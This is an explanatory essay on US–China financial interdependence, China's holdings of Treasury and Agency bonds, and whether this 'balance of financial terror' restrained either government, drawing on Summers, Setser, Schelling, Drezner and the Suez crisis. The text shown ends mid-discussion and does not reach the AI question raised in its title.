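# US–China financial interdependence and the "balance of financial terror": did mutual exposure restrain either side, and what does it imply for shared stakes in AI?

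## How China became one of America's largest creditors

In 2004 the economist Lawrence Summers used the phrase "balance of financial terror" for America's dependence on loans from foreign governments, chiefly Japan's and China's, which could not stop lending without hurting their own economies. China's lending then grew fast. By the early 2010s China held about $1.3 trillion of US government debt, more than any other foreign country, and writers were using Summers's phrase for the US–China relationship in particular. Economists and officials still disagree about whether the debt restrained either government and which of the two it left more exposed.

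Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who was then president of Harvard, gave his warning on 23 March 2004 at the Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank. *Power and Financial Interdependence* (Setser, 2024) treats the speech as the start of the debate. Summers found "something odd about the world's greatest power being the world's greatest debtor", and he disliked that the lenders were governments, which could change course for political reasons. He said Japan and China had little incentive to dump their American bonds because doing so would hurt their own economies, and he thought this argument strong enough that a prudent person would avoid immediate concern. But he said it was imprudent for a country to count on "a kind of balance of financial terror" to keep foreign governments from selling their reserves and unsettling its economy.

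Setser also quotes the definition Summers gave in a lecture that October. Summers used the phrase for a situation in which Americans "rely on the costs to others of not financing our current account deficit" as their assurance that the money will keep coming. He allowed that the term might overdramatize the problem. His definition is narrower than the phrase sounds, since it involves no threat. It describes a borrower who feels safe because the lender would lose by leaving. How good a reason that is depends on why China was lending, and how much.

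### From trade deficit to bond purchases

A current account deficit is the amount by which a country's payments to the rest of the world for goods, services and income exceed its earnings from abroad. Foreigners have to cover the gap by lending to the country or buying its assets. The American deficit grew from 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1997 to 5.8% in 2004, a record at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Is the U.S. Trade Deficit Caused by a Global Saving Glut?* (2005). Bernanke put the 2004 figure at $666 billion in *The Global Saving Glut and the U.S. Current Account Deficit* (2005). In an October 2004 lecture, *The U.S. Current Account Deficit and the Global Economy*, Summers calculated that the United States was absorbing close to two-thirds of the combined surpluses of all surplus countries.

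Private investors financed most of the existing US deficit in the late 1990s, and Americans could take their purchases as a sign of confidence. By 2003 foreign central banks were buying more than $200 billion of US assets a year, against a deficit of $542 billion, according to *Could Overseas Financing Hurt the US?* (Ip 2004) in the *Wall Street Journal*. Summers raised this shift repeatedly. In a later talk, published as Harvard University's *Remarks on the Current Account Deficit*, he complained that the inflows were debt rather than equity, came heavily from central banks and governments, and paid for consumption. Unlike a private investor, a central bank may buy bonds for reasons other than the return, and China bought them because of the exchange rate.

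When a factory in Guangdong sells a million dollars' worth of shoes to an American retailer, it receives dollars but pays its workers in renminbi, the Chinese currency, so it sells the dollars to its bank. Chinese exporters brought in far more dollars this way than importers needed. Without government intervention, the excess would have pushed the dollar down against the renminbi, and the retailer's next order of shoes would have cost more. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, prevented this by buying as many of the excess dollars as it took to hold the exchange rate it wanted, paying with newly created renminbi. To keep the new money from overheating the economy, it then drew renminbi back in by selling its own bills to Chinese banks, which economists call sterilization. This left the central bank with debts in renminbi at home and dollar assets abroad.

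Those dollars went into China's foreign exchange reserves, the foreign-currency assets that a country's central bank or its agent holds. China's agent is the State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE). *China's Holdings of U.S. Securities* (Morrison and Labonte, 2009) points out that plain dollars earn no interest, so SAFE put them into bonds, mostly Treasury securities and Agency bonds. Treasury securities, or Treasuries, are the bonds, notes and bills that the US federal government issues to borrow money. Agency bonds are issued or guaranteed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and similar government-sponsored bodies to channel credit into American housing.

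People feared a large Chinese sale of US bonds because it could raise American interest rates. A bond promises fixed payments, so the less a buyer pays for it, the higher the buyer's return, or yield. A note that will pay $105 in a year yields 5% to someone who buys it for $100. If a wave of selling knocks the price down to $99, the same note yields about 6.1%, and the government will have to offer roughly that much on its next loan. Mortgage rates tend to follow. Steady buying holds bond prices up and yields down, so Chinese purchases made it a little cheaper for Americans to borrow. This helped Americans go on buying imports, which sent more dollars to China.

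Trade with the United States supplied only some of China's dollars, so the bilateral trade deficit doesn't measure how much China lent. Morrison and Labonte also list foreign companies building plants in China and "hot money" from speculators betting that the renminbi would rise. China had trade surpluses with other countries too.

Second, China had less choice than Summers's phrase "discretionary acts" suggested. Once Beijing had settled on an exchange rate, the number of dollars it had to buy followed more or less automatically. Nor could it easily put them somewhere else. The 2013 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *China's Holdings of U.S. Securities* reports that many analysts thought only the American debt market was large enough to absorb so much money. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The balance of financial terror, circa August 9, 2007* (2007), a switch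 into euros would have driven the euro up against the dollar. A renminbi pegged to the dollar would then have fallen against the euro as well, causing a dispute with Europe. Beijing's real discretion was over the currency policy itself, which it could drop whenever it liked, though doing so would have hurt its exporters.

### The build-up, 2004 to 2013

When Summers gave his first speech, China was still a fairly small lender. At the end of 2004 it had about $600 billion of reserves, including, by Setser's count, $235 billion of Treasuries and $135 billion of Agency bonds. Japan held about three times as many Treasuries. Setser calls the warning "early", which seems fair, since China's holdings rose most steeply afterwards. The table's reserve figures come from the Congressional Research Service, and its Treasury holdings come from the U.S. Treasury Department's *Major Foreign Holders of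 Treasury Securities*, whose figure for 2004 is slightly lower than Setser's.

| End of year | China's reserves ($bn) | Reserves as % of China's GDP | Recorded holdings of Treasuries ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 212 | 16 | 79 |
| 2004 | 610 | 32 | 223 |
| 2005 | 819 | 37 | 310 |
| 2006 | 1,069 | 40 | 397 |
| 2007 | 1,528 | 45 | 478 |
| 2008 | 1,946 | 45 | 727 |
| 2009 | 2,399 | 48 | 895 |
| 2010 | 2,847 | 48 | 1,160 |
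| 2011 | 3,181 | 44 | 1,152 |
| 2012 | 3,341 | 41 | 1,220 |

By the middle of 2008, just before the worst of the financial crisis, China had more than $1.8 trillion of reserves, including about $520 billion in Treasuries and $527 billion in Agency bonds. Setser puts the total at more than $2 trillion by including dollars that the government had placed with state banks. China's annual GDP was then about $4 trillion. That September, China overtook Japan as the largest foreign holder of Treasuries, with $618.2 billion to Japan's $617.5 billion. The crisis then led SAFE to move out of Agency bonds and further into Treasuries. In the U.S. Treasury Department series, China's holdings reached $1,315 billion in July 2011, dipped, and then peaked at $1,317 billion in November 2013. By the end of 2025, they had fallen to little more than half of that peak.

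These figures are less exact than they look. They come from the Treasury International Capital (TIC) data, which the Treasury Department compiles largely from custodians in the United States. Custodians are institutions that hold securities for their owners, who may live abroad. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Report on Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2009) gives the example of a German investor who buys an American bond and leaves it with a Swiss bank, which keeps it with a bank in New York. The New York bank knows only its Swiss client, so it reports the bond as Swiss-owned.

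The distortion was large for China. The monthly series wrongly suggested that China was selling Treasuries in early 2010, because it showed holdings falling from $895 billion in December 2009 to $844 billion in June 2010. The Treasury Department's more thorough annual survey later raised the June figure to $1,112 billion and cut Britain's from $364 billion to $95 billion. The two changes were almost equal, at about $268 billion and $269 billion, so the obvious explanation is that China had been buying through London. This correction was unusually large, but every June survey from 2002 to 2011 raised China's total. The holdings in the table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and some of the apparent jump in 2010 consists of bonds that China already owned.

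### More dollars than new Treasuries

In the years before the crisis, China had more dollars to invest than the US budget deficit could absorb, though commentators often described it as the deficit's financier. The next table compares the growth of China's reserves, the US Treasury's net issuance of notes (new notes sold minus old ones repaid), and the rise in China's recorded holdings of Treasuries. The first two amounts are from Setser and the third is from the U.S. Treasury Department series.

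| Year | Growth of China's reserves ($bn) | Rise in China's recorded Treasuries ($bn) | Net US issuance of notes ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 250 | 87 | 216 |
| 2006 | almost 300 | 87 | 203 |
| 2007 | over 450 | 81 | 134 |

The comparison is approximate. The issuance figures cover US fiscal years, which end in September, and Setser uses balance-of-payments flows, so his reserve figures differ from the year-to-year changes in the earlier table. These differences are far too small to explain the gap between reserve growth and issuance. In 2007 China's reserves grew by more than three times the net supply of new notes. Its recorded purchases of Treasuries were large, equal to between two-fifths and three-fifths of net issuance, but they used only a fraction of the money added to its reserves.

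China was also competing with other foreign buyers for Treasuries. In the U.S. Treasury Department survey, the stock of marketable Treasuries other than short-term bills grew by $812 billion between June 2004 and June 2008, and foreign holdings of them grew by almost as much, $785 billion. (The department warns that it values the two slightly differently.) Over roughly the same four years, by Setser's estimate, SAFE needed to invest another $1 trillion of dollar reserves, more than new Treasuries could have absorbed even if no one else had bought any.

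China bought Agency bonds, which paid a bit more than Treasuries and which most investors assumed the US government would stand behind. In the year to June 2008, according to Morrison and Labonte, China added $151 billion of long-term Agency bonds and only $55 billion of long-term Treasuries. By the end of that period, it held $527 billion of long-term Agency bonds, 36% of the foreign-held total. About $369 billion of that was in asset-backed securities, which pass on the payments from pools of loans, mostly home mortgages. China's central bank had become one of the big lenders to American homebuyers through a currency policy meant to help Chinese exporters.

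Hardly anyone noticed how many Agency bonds China owned. According to Setser, public debate at the time tended to focus exclusively on China's Treasuries. Summers himself, in the March speech, had talked about the risk that Japan or China would "dump treasury bills". The data surely explain part of this. The Treasury Department's monthly country list covered only Treasuries. Monthly figures for Agency bonds existed, but they recorded purchases by the place of the transaction, so a Chinese order placed through London counted as British. Proper figures for China's Agency holdings came once a year and very late. The numbers for June 2008 first appeared on 27 February 2009, in the U.S. Treasury Department's *Preliminary Report on Foreign Holdings of U.S. Securities at End-June 2008* (2009), after the government had already rescued Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In May, the Washington Times (2009)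 was still reporting as news that China had owned more Agency bonds than long-term Treasuries.

Politics probably also helped focus attention on Treasuries rather than Agency debt. "China owns our national debt" is easy to say in a speech and fits an argument Americans were already having about government spending, while mortgage finance has no such slogan. But overlooking Agency debt mattered, because Treasuries made up only 43% of the $1.2 trillion of American securities that China held in June 2008, and because the risks were different. As the Washington Times noted, no explicit federal guarantee backed the debts of Fannie and Freddie before the rescue, so their lenders had to worry about being repaid, whereas lenders to the Treasury had to worry about inflation and the dollar. For this reason, Setser considers the Agency market the most important test of the balance of financial terror.

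After 2008 the shortage of Treasuries disappeared. Federal debt in private and foreign hands rose from $3.0 trillion in 2002 to $9.9 trillion in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. China's holdings therefore grew much faster in dollars than as a share of the market. Morrison and Labonte put that share at 12.1% in March 2009, and it was still about 12% at the end of 2012, after China had added over $450 billion in Treasuries. The trillion-dollar headlines date from the years after 2010, but China accounted for a larger share of the market for new American debt around 2006 and 2007, when its total holdings were less than half as big.

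### Who could hurt whom?

People disagreed almost at once about what this meant. A month after the March speech, Ip asked his readers to imagine a standoff over Taiwan in which China stopped buying American bonds or sold the ones it had. Bond prices would fall, yields and mortgage rates would rise, and the US economy would weaken. Rahm Emanuel, then a congressman from Illinois, feared that Washington had now given China "veto power over our economic and security independence". He pointed to the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States used its financial power to force Britain and France out of Egypt.

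Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that foreign central banks' holdings, though large, were small compared with the volume of trading in US debt. Most of the holdings were also short-term, and yields on short-term debt depend more on the Federal Reserve's own policy than on who is buying or selling. Nicholas Lardy, a specialist on the Chinese economy, argued that China had its own reasons to keep buying dollars. If it stopped, the renminbi would rise and exporters would suffer, and China's leaders connected export jobs with political stability.

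Greenspan and Lardy were both reassuring, but for largely unrelated reasons. If Greenspan was right that a Chinese sale would do America little harm, China's own losses hardly matter. Lardy's point matters most if a sale would hurt America, because the prospect of those losses is then what deters China from selling. Only Lardy's argument describes a balance of terror, in which each country is in some sense the other's hostage.

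Even then the balance is lopsided. In the Cold War both sides could answer a nuclear attack in kind, but Setser points out that the US government had no comparable stock of Chinese bonds to sell in return. China stood to lose sales to American customers, since its economy relied far more on US demand than the US economy did on Chinese demand. That loss would have come through a slump or a trade war, more slowly than a fall in bond prices, and both sides would have had much less control over it. Writing twenty years after Summers's speech, Setser doubts that anyone can settle which side could hurt the other, and how much harm it would do itself by trying, without a crisis that puts the question to the test.

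## The view that each country held the other hostage

Kings who did not trust each other sometimes exchanged hostages. A king might send his daughter to live at his enemy's court, where she would suffer if he broke the peace. In the 2000s, several economists and commentators thought China and the United States had ended up in a similar mutual hostage arrangement without anyone planning it. Each country had something valuable that the other could damage, so each had a reason to avoid harming the other. This is the best argument that the debt restrained both governments.

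### Why anyone would give a hostage

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic during the Cold War. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he observed that others have little reason to trust a promise when the person making it would gain by breaking it, so people look for ways to ensure that they would lose by breaking it. Companies benefit from their "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company that could ignore its contracts. A kidnapper who wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will inform on him, has a harder problem. Schelling suggested that the victim might do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could reveal it if the victim talked.

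Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, took hostages more literally. He imagined every American five-year-old going to kindergarten in Russia, with each year's class arriving before the last one left. He thought the United States would then never start a nuclear war, but he couldn't be sure the Russians would be sure of this. A hostage is useful only if the person holding it believes the giver cares, and a king who gives up his daughter may be unable to prove that he loves her. Schelling also saw that a country puts its people at the enemy's mercy just as surely by leaving its cities undefended. He therefore considered a stable nuclear balance of terror "equivalent to a total exchange of all conceivable hostages".

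The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to contracts between firms. A supplier may refuse to build a factory that is useful to only one customer unless the customer also puts up something it will lose by cancelling. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) distinguished such commitments, which both parties make to protect a relationship, from threats, which one party makes to gain an advantage. He also pointed out that the other side may be tempted to keep a hostage that is too attractive, so a king who loves two daughters equally should send the plainer one.

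China's holdings of US bonds fit Williamson's description of a commitment poorly. Beijing bought them to hold down its currency, and neither government was trying to reassure the other. An accidental hostage can still make a government cautious, but the two governments had not agreed on what counted as bad behavior or what would happen to the bonds if it occurred.

### How large a stake has to be

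A government that is considering a hostile act has enough reason to hold back if

*p* × *V* + *C* > *G*

*G* is what the government expects to gain from the act. *V* is the value of the irreplaceable part of its stake, and *p* is the chance that the act will make it lose that part. *C* covers other costs, such as lost trade. Forfeiture is the actual loss of a stake after a hostile act. A loss that was coming anyway doesn't count, since good behavior would not have prevented it. Restraint is mutual only if the inequality holds for both governments, each with its own numbers.

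The obvious hostile act for China was to dump its American bonds. Doing so would have risked the value of those bonds, and the largest other cost would have been damage to its export market. The political scientist Joseph Nye described both in *The Dollar and the Dragon* (The Moscow Times, 2010). He wrote that if China brought the United States to its knees by selling dollars, it "might bring itself to its ankles in the process".

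The United States had less to lose from provoking China, for example with steep tariffs or more support for Taiwan, than the size of its debt to China suggests. Americans had already spent the money, and the owner of a Treasury can't demand repayment before the bond matures. China could, however, refuse to lend more. In an August 2007 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Setser estimated that China's government would lend the United States between $350 billion and $400 billion that year. Subtracting American money flowing into China still left at least $300 billion to help cover a current account deficit of more than $800 billion.

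The United States could have replaced most of that money by offering other lenders a higher yield, and the Federal Reserve could also have bought bonds. So *V* for the United States was the extra interest Americans would have had to pay, which was much less than the loans themselves.

China's exposure is easier to quantify. In mid-2008 it held $1.2 trillion of American securities, equal to about 30% of its GDP. If a Chinese sell-off had pushed the dollar down by 10% against the renminbi, those securities would have lost a tenth of their value in renminbi, or about $120 billion (3% of GDP). The loss would have fallen mainly on the central bank, which owed renminbi and owned dollars. If the sell-off had also cut bond prices by 5%, the paper loss would have grown by roughly 1.5% of GDP.

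Drezner (2010), in *U.S. Debt to China*, gave the same figure of 3% for a 10% rise in the renminbi, in testimony to a congressional commission. (His estimate that Chinese state investors had roughly $3 trillion of US assets in September 2008 looks much too high, since it is well above Setser's total for China's reserves in all currencies.)

Confiscation would have put the whole 30% at risk. If Beijing had thought there was a one-in-ten chance of confiscation, its expected loss would again have been 3% of GDP. That is a lot to lose in a dispute over tariffs, but probably not enough to determine whether China went to war over Taiwan, where its leaders would think far more was at stake. Setser made the same exception in 2007, when he called a Chinese cut-off a "remote" possibility unless there was a confrontation over Taiwan.

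Setser also doubted that the 3% would deter China from ending its lending, as most people assumed, for fear of "shooting itself in the foot". He argued that China was already hurting itself by lending, because the dollar would eventually fall against the renminbi and every new bond added to the loss. He compared China to a bank with a failing customer, which loses less by cutting the customer off early than by making ever bigger loans to delay the loss. If he was right, much of the currency loss in the example would have happened anyway, and only the part that a sell-off would have added belongs in the inequality.

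He thought China held back because of the harm to its exporters, as Lardy had also argued. But the exporters' interests were not the same as those of China as a whole. On this account, the restraint depended on who was winning the argument over economic policy in Beijing, and it could weaken even if China's bond holdings stayed the same.

### The same bonds as weapon and hostage

China's holdings of US bonds gave it leverage because it could sell them, but they also left it exposed because the bonds could lose value or Washington could freeze them. An asset freeze leaves ownership unchanged but stops the owner from using or selling the asset. Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Cracks in the Global Monetary Architecture* (2025), published by the Italian research institute IAI, warns that steps like this could undermine the belief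 that reserve currencies are inherently safe.

Each bond purchase therefore increased both China's ability to harm the United States and its own exposure, which is why people could disagree so completely about which country should worry. Selling the bonds would have reduced that exposure, because Washington could no longer freeze a bond once China had sold it and moved the money out of dollars. *V* in the inequality would therefore have shrunk as the sale went on, so the bonds restrained China most before it started selling.

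China's bonds were also a hostage that the United States could gain by keeping, like the attractive daughter in Williamson's example. If the United States refused to repay China, it would keep the money. China's main protection was that a default would have frightened the United States' other lenders.

Some Chinese economists saw China's dollar holdings more as a vulnerability than as a weapon. He Fan and a co-author named Zhang, both of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in 2006 that trade surpluses and reserves had "put Asian economies in a position as hostage" and warned that a sudden drop in the dollar would cause huge losses. They also connected China's surplus with a distorted distribution of income and lost job opportunities, and complained that constant sterilization left central banks less room to run monetary policy. They advised reducing the exposure. Setser, who quotes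 them, noticed that he was making nearly the same argument from the American side.

The financial crisis made these fears more concrete. At talks in December 2008, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, vice premier Wang Qishan asked the United States to "guarantee the safety of China's assets and investments". In *China's Bad Debtor*, published by Project Syndicate, the economist Yu Yongding listed three dangers to China's reserves: the dollar could buy less, the prices of US government securities could fall, and inflation might follow in the longer run. He thought the United States should compensate China if it couldn't protect the value of those securities.

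These statements show that people in China understood how exposed the country was, but they are weaker evidence that the exposure restrained it. Yu was worried about losses from American economic policy, which would have hurt China however well it behaved. The risk of such losses gave China a reason to reduce its exposure, but no reason to act with restraint.

### Reserves as collateral

The economists Michael Dooley, David Folkerts-Landau and Peter Garber argued in a series of papers in the 2000s that China's reserves were a useful hostage because they served as collateral, like a house that a bank can take if the borrower stops paying.

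Their theory starts with a poor country that wants foreign companies to build factories. The companies worry that its government will seize the factories once they are running, and no international court can reliably prevent that. So the country first exports more than it imports and invests the proceeds in bonds held in the United States. If it later seizes the factories, the United States can seize the bonds. Suppose foreigners own $100 million of factories in Guangdong and China owns $100 million of bonds in New York. China would gain nothing by taking the factories if it were certain to lose the bonds.

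This would explain why a poor country was lending cheaply to a rich one. The low interest on the bonds was part of what China paid to attract foreign factories and the jobs and know-how they brought. It also reversed the usual worry about American deficits, because if the bonds China held were collateral, each year of deficits added to the security behind the relationship.

In *The Revived Bretton Woods System's First Decade* (2014), Dooley, Folkerts-Landau and Garber noted that the system had survived the 2008 crisis. They expected China to "graduate" within a few years from the periphery of poorer exporting countries to the center, and thought this might happen smoothly or bring repeated financial crises.

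The collateral theory describes a real deterrent against expropriation, but it is harder to believe as an explanation of why China bought the bonds. No contract or treaty pledged the reserves to foreign investors, and China's management of its exchange rate explains the purchases without any need for collateral. The system's survival doesn't settle the question, because a government trying to protect its exporters would also have kept buying. The theory also covers only a narrow kind of hostile act. A deterrent against seizing foreign-owned factories in Guangdong would not obviously prevent a conflict in the Taiwan Strait.

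### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Many people took up the nuclear comparison in Summers's phrase. After Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson led a delegation to Beijing in late 2006, the Washington Post's *What Will China Do With All That Money?* considered whether China might launch a "financial first strike" by dumping Treasuries. It judged that China was deterred, as the Soviet Union had been, by a "financial doomsday machine" that would automatically punish the Chinese economy and put at risk the 40% of China's GDP that came from its international connections. That figure is better read as an upper limit on what was at risk, since much of this business was with other countries. Drezner also thought close economic ties would make the incentives in global finance look more like those of nuclear deterrence. He expected the result to be peaceful but nervous.

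Setser pointed out that the US government had no comparable stock of Chinese bonds to sell in return. He adds that, at the time, it couldn't have used sanctions to force private American investors to sell their Chinese bonds either. China's main punishment would have been the exports it lost if its biggest customer fell into recession. As a deterrent, this had one advantage over a threat to retaliate, which might be a bluff, because it didn't depend on a decision in Washington. But Washington couldn't have directed the recession at China or ended it if China backed down, and the recession would have done a lot of damage in the US.

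More fundamentally, the comparison fails Schelling's own test. He called a nuclear balance stable only if neither side could use a surprise attack to destroy the other's ability to strike back. Submarines and hardened silos protect that ability, but bonds held in New York had no such protection, because a single American order could freeze them. China would have lost both access to its money and the ability to dump whatever bonds the order reached, though it could still have stopped lending and retaliated against American companies. China had no comparable first strike, because selling a trillion dollars of bonds takes time and Washington could have frozen the rest as soon as it understood what was happening.

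Bonds also differ from missiles because a country can sell them a little at a time. China could have sold $10 billion in bonds as a warning and waited for a response. Schelling argued in 1956 that a threat is often more believable when the people making it can break it into small steps, since carrying out each step does them little harm. Fear of a financial catastrophe might therefore have prevented an all-out sale but not small ones.

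A Chinese threat wasn't necessarily empty just because carrying it out would have hurt China. Schelling insisted that a threat can work even when the threatener would suffer more than the victim, provided the threatener can commit to carrying it out. A nuclear-armed state is in roughly this position. Beijing never found a convincing way to commit itself. When Chinese researchers hinted in August 2007 that China might use its reserves against American trade legislation, the economist Menzie Chinn said, "It's not really a credible threat."

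### Do financial ties prevent conflict?

The US–China case is only one example, so evidence from other countries helps show whether financial ties prevent fighting. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001). *Investing in the Peace* covers pairs of countries between 1951 and 1985 that were neighbors or included a major power. It compares the number of new military disputes, from threats of force up to war, with two measures of financial connection. These were foreign direct investment, which is money that companies put into businesses abroad, and how freely each government let money cross its borders.

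In the full model, a typical pair of neighbors had about a 1% chance of a new dispute each year. With both financial measures one standard deviation higher, the chance fell to about 0.3%, or 27% of its original level. This effect is large, and it remained after controlling for trade, democracy and alliances.

The study by Gartzke and colleagues supports the hostage view less than it first appears to. It measured direct investment but left out holdings of bonds and shares because the data were too sparse. The full model also covered only 2,133 observations, each of one pair of countries in one year. In that model, pairs in which one country pegged its currency to the other's had more disputes. Gartzke and colleagues suspected that the pegs often reflected old colonial ties and resentments, so the result may reveal little about China. Still, a currency pegged to the dollar is much closer to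 China's situation than direct investment is.

Gartzke and colleagues' explanation is a bigger problem for the hostage view. They deny that the fear of losing economic benefits usually prevents conflict, and they illustrate this with a bargaining game. Two countries are dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth $30 on average, and each will accept any offer of $30 or more. If trade gives each country another $10 as long as they stay at peace, the country making the offer can cut it to $20, because the other will still end up with $30 by accepting.

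In their model, wars happen because countries misjudge how willing their opponents are to fight. The extra $10 doesn't correct such mistakes, so it changes what each side can demand but not the risk of war. Applied to China, this would mean that Washington could see how much Beijing stood to lose and demand more, until those potential losses no longer restrained Beijing.

They allow an exception when the losses would be greater than anything the two sides are arguing about, as in nuclear war and sometimes in minor quarrels between countries with close economic ties. The worked example fits this fairly well, since 3% of GDP is more than most trade disputes are worth but less than a government might risk for territory it considers its own.

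Gartzke and colleagues think financial ties keep the peace mainly by letting governments show how determined they are without shooting. A government that damages a valuable relationship shows that it cares about the issue, and its opponent can back down before anyone fights. In the Agadir crisis of 1911, one of their examples, France sent troops to Fez, in Morocco, and Germany demanded compensation. When talks broke down, France and Britain began pulling money out of German banks. By September Germany had a financial crisis that threatened its ability to exchange its currency for gold, and in November it accepted a French protectorate over Morocco.

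Evidence from before the Second World War is less encouraging. Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996) covered the years 1870 to 1938 and included 270 military disputes and 14 wars. It found that countries with extensive economic links were more likely to have disputes, and that the links made no difference to whether they went to war. Peace through trade was most likely where the dependence was mutual, which gives the hostage view some support. Gartzke and colleagues suspect that the way Barbieri measured interdependence produced the result.

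Central banks before 1914 are the most awkward case for the view that financial ties restrain governments. Drezner, drawing on the economic historian Barry Eichengreen, describes how these banks rescued one another while their governments were preparing for a possible war. The Bank of England and the Bank of France helped Germany's Reichsbank in 1898, and the Bank of France and the Reichsbank helped the Bank of England in 1906 and 1907. The bankers acted on their countries' stake in one another's financial stability, but that stake did not prevent the war.

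The cooperation began to break down with the Agadir crisis, in which Gartzke and colleagues see finance replacing force. France and Britain got their way without fighting, but Germany had learned how much its financial exposure could hurt it, and the Reichsbank began hoarding gold in preparation for war.

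## The views that only one side held the leverage

In the Agadir crisis, Germany, the borrower, suffered more than its French and British lenders. In 1977 the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued as a general rule that when two countries depend on each other unequally, the one that would lose less from a break can gain by threatening it.

Writers who applied the rule to China and the United States reached opposite conclusions. Some thought China would lose less, because it was the creditor. Others thought that a debt this large was mainly China's problem, or that a Chinese threat to sell it was empty.

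### The case for the creditor

Setser (2008) argued in *Sovereign Wealth and Sovereign Power* that the creditor held the leverage. He thought that if China or Russia decided to reduce its dollar holdings, the United States would probably suffer more than that country. The report appeared in September 2008, the month Lehman Brothers failed.

In the past, he wrote, reserves had tended to constrain the countries that held them. A small country held dollars because it would need them in a crisis, so it couldn't sell them without endangering itself. By 2008 China and several oil exporters had far more reserves than they needed for safety. They could stop buying dollars, or even sell some, without risking a crisis at home, and slower reserve growth would have helped them control inflation. They could also turn to the euro.

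In the 1960s, Germany and Japan could have demanded gold for their dollars, but they were reluctant to threaten this because they relied on American military protection. China was not an American ally and did not have this reason to hold back.

Setser doubted that anyone else would lend the United States as much on the same terms, because few private investors will make a loan they expect to lose money on. American banks and households had also borrowed heavily, so a sharp rise in interest rates could have forced them to sell assets into a falling market.

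Setser also put numbers on his earlier point that lending hurt China. If the renminbi was undervalued by a third, China could expect to lose more than 5% of its 2007 GDP on the reserves it added that year alone. By comparison, the Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Europe after the Second World War, had cost American taxpayers an average of 1.1% of GDP a year. Setser thought it risky to assume that Beijing would accept such losses indefinitely.

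### Suez, 1956

Setser's main precedent was the Suez crisis, which Emanuel had also raised in 2004. After President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal, Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt. The United States and the UN General Assembly wanted them out.

Britain had promised to keep the pound at a fixed rate against the dollar, so it had to use its gold and dollar reserves to buy any pounds that people wanted to sell at that rate. Once investors suspected that the reserves might run out, they had good reason to sell their pounds quickly, which drained the reserves faster. Britain needed a loan to stop the run. Washington would not help, or support a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), unless Britain withdrew. After Britain withdrew, the United States backed a larger IMF loan than people had expected.

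Setser reports that the US government reduced its own holdings of pounds by only about $11 million between the end of September and the end of December. Britain's total drain from September through November was $450 million, about forty times as much. Prime Minister Anthony Eden and his chancellor, Harold Macmillan, were nevertheless convinced that the US government had caused the run. The historian Scott Lucas concluded that the Americans "merely had to refuse to support" the pound.

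The comparison with the United States in 2008 is imperfect, as Setser acknowledged. Washington had made no promise about the value of the dollar, so it had no reserves for a run to exhaust. If foreigners sold dollars, the dollar would fall, and because America's debts were in dollars, foreigners who still held them would bear much of the loss. But the United States was worse placed on its current account, with a deficit of $750 billion in 2007, or more than $60 billion a month, while Britain had a small surplus in 1956. Britain's main lender was also a close ally, whose support it had taken for granted.

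### Why a lender can apply pressure without selling

A borrower with a deficit has to keep taking out new loans to cover it, and also has to replace old loans as they fall due. Suppose a country owes foreigners $1,000 in bonds. This year $200 of those bonds mature, and the country spends $60 more abroad than it earns. It must sell foreigners $260 of new bonds to carry on as before.

Suppose also that one lender normally buys $80 of those bonds, using $40 from its own maturing bonds and $40 of fresh money. If it stops buying, it sells nothing and collects its $40. The country must still persuade other investors to buy $80 more than they had planned, by offering a higher yield or letting its currency fall, or else it must spend less. Other investors would have to absorb the same $80 if the lender kept buying but sold $80 of its old bonds.

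China was a lender of this kind in 2007. By Setser's estimate, the foreign assets of its central bank, state banks and sovereign wealth fund grew by $600 billion that year and might grow by $800 billion in 2008, which was more than Russia's entire reserves. He thought the difference between stopping purchases and selling existing assets was "rather academic" for a country whose holdings were growing so fast.

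China could also have applied pressure while continuing to lend. It could have sold riskier American bonds, such as Agencies, and bought Treasuries with the money. The dollar would not have fallen against the renminbi, so Chinese exporters would have been safe, but the American mortgage market would have lost a major buyer. This weakens Lardy's reassurance that China would keep buying dollars to protect its exporters, since it could have done so and still applied pressure. China could also have kept holding down the renminbi while putting its new money into euros.

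Setser considered quiet pressure more believable than an open threat. Treasury yields might rise during a dispute over Taiwan, and American officials might wonder whether Beijing was behind it, as Eden and Macmillan had wondered about Washington. The American officials might then avoid the next dispute without Beijing having to make a threat.

The record up to 2008 gave Setser little support. China and Russia had opposed Washington at the UN but still bought the US bonds that financed the war in Iraq. Setser himself wrote that the balance of financial terror had so far constrained the creditors "far more obviously than the debtors". His report warned about what might happen if the borrowing continued.

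### The case for the debtor

The political scientist Daniel Drezner thought such warnings were exaggerated. The Strauss Center's *Bad Debts* (2009) reports a talk he gave in Texas that November, in which he adapted the old joke about banks and big borrowers. He said that a country that owes China a couple of billion dollars has a problem, but if it owes $2.3 trillion, "it is China's problem".

Drezner makes the argument behind the joke in *Bad Debts* (2009), an article in *International Security*, and in his 2010 testimony. It depends on the difference between deterrence, which dissuades a rival from acting, and compellence, which makes a rival change what it is already doing. Drezner concluded that credit had strengthened China's ability to deter but added little to its ability to compel.

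Drezner began by granting that money makes a country harder to pressure. A government with large reserves doesn't need emergency loans, so lenders can't impose conditions on it. From 2006, he wrote, Beijing effectively vetoed any discussion in the IMF of whether its currency was fundamentally misaligned.

He also granted that a creditor can buy concessions from a small or weak country. In 2007 SAFE bought $300 million of Costa Rican bonds and China added $150 million in aid, in exchange for Costa Rica switching diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing. In February 2009 Chinese banks agreed to deals worth more than $40 billion with state oil companies in Russia, Iran, Venezuela and Brazil. China got good terms because these countries, unlike the United States, had trouble borrowing elsewhere.

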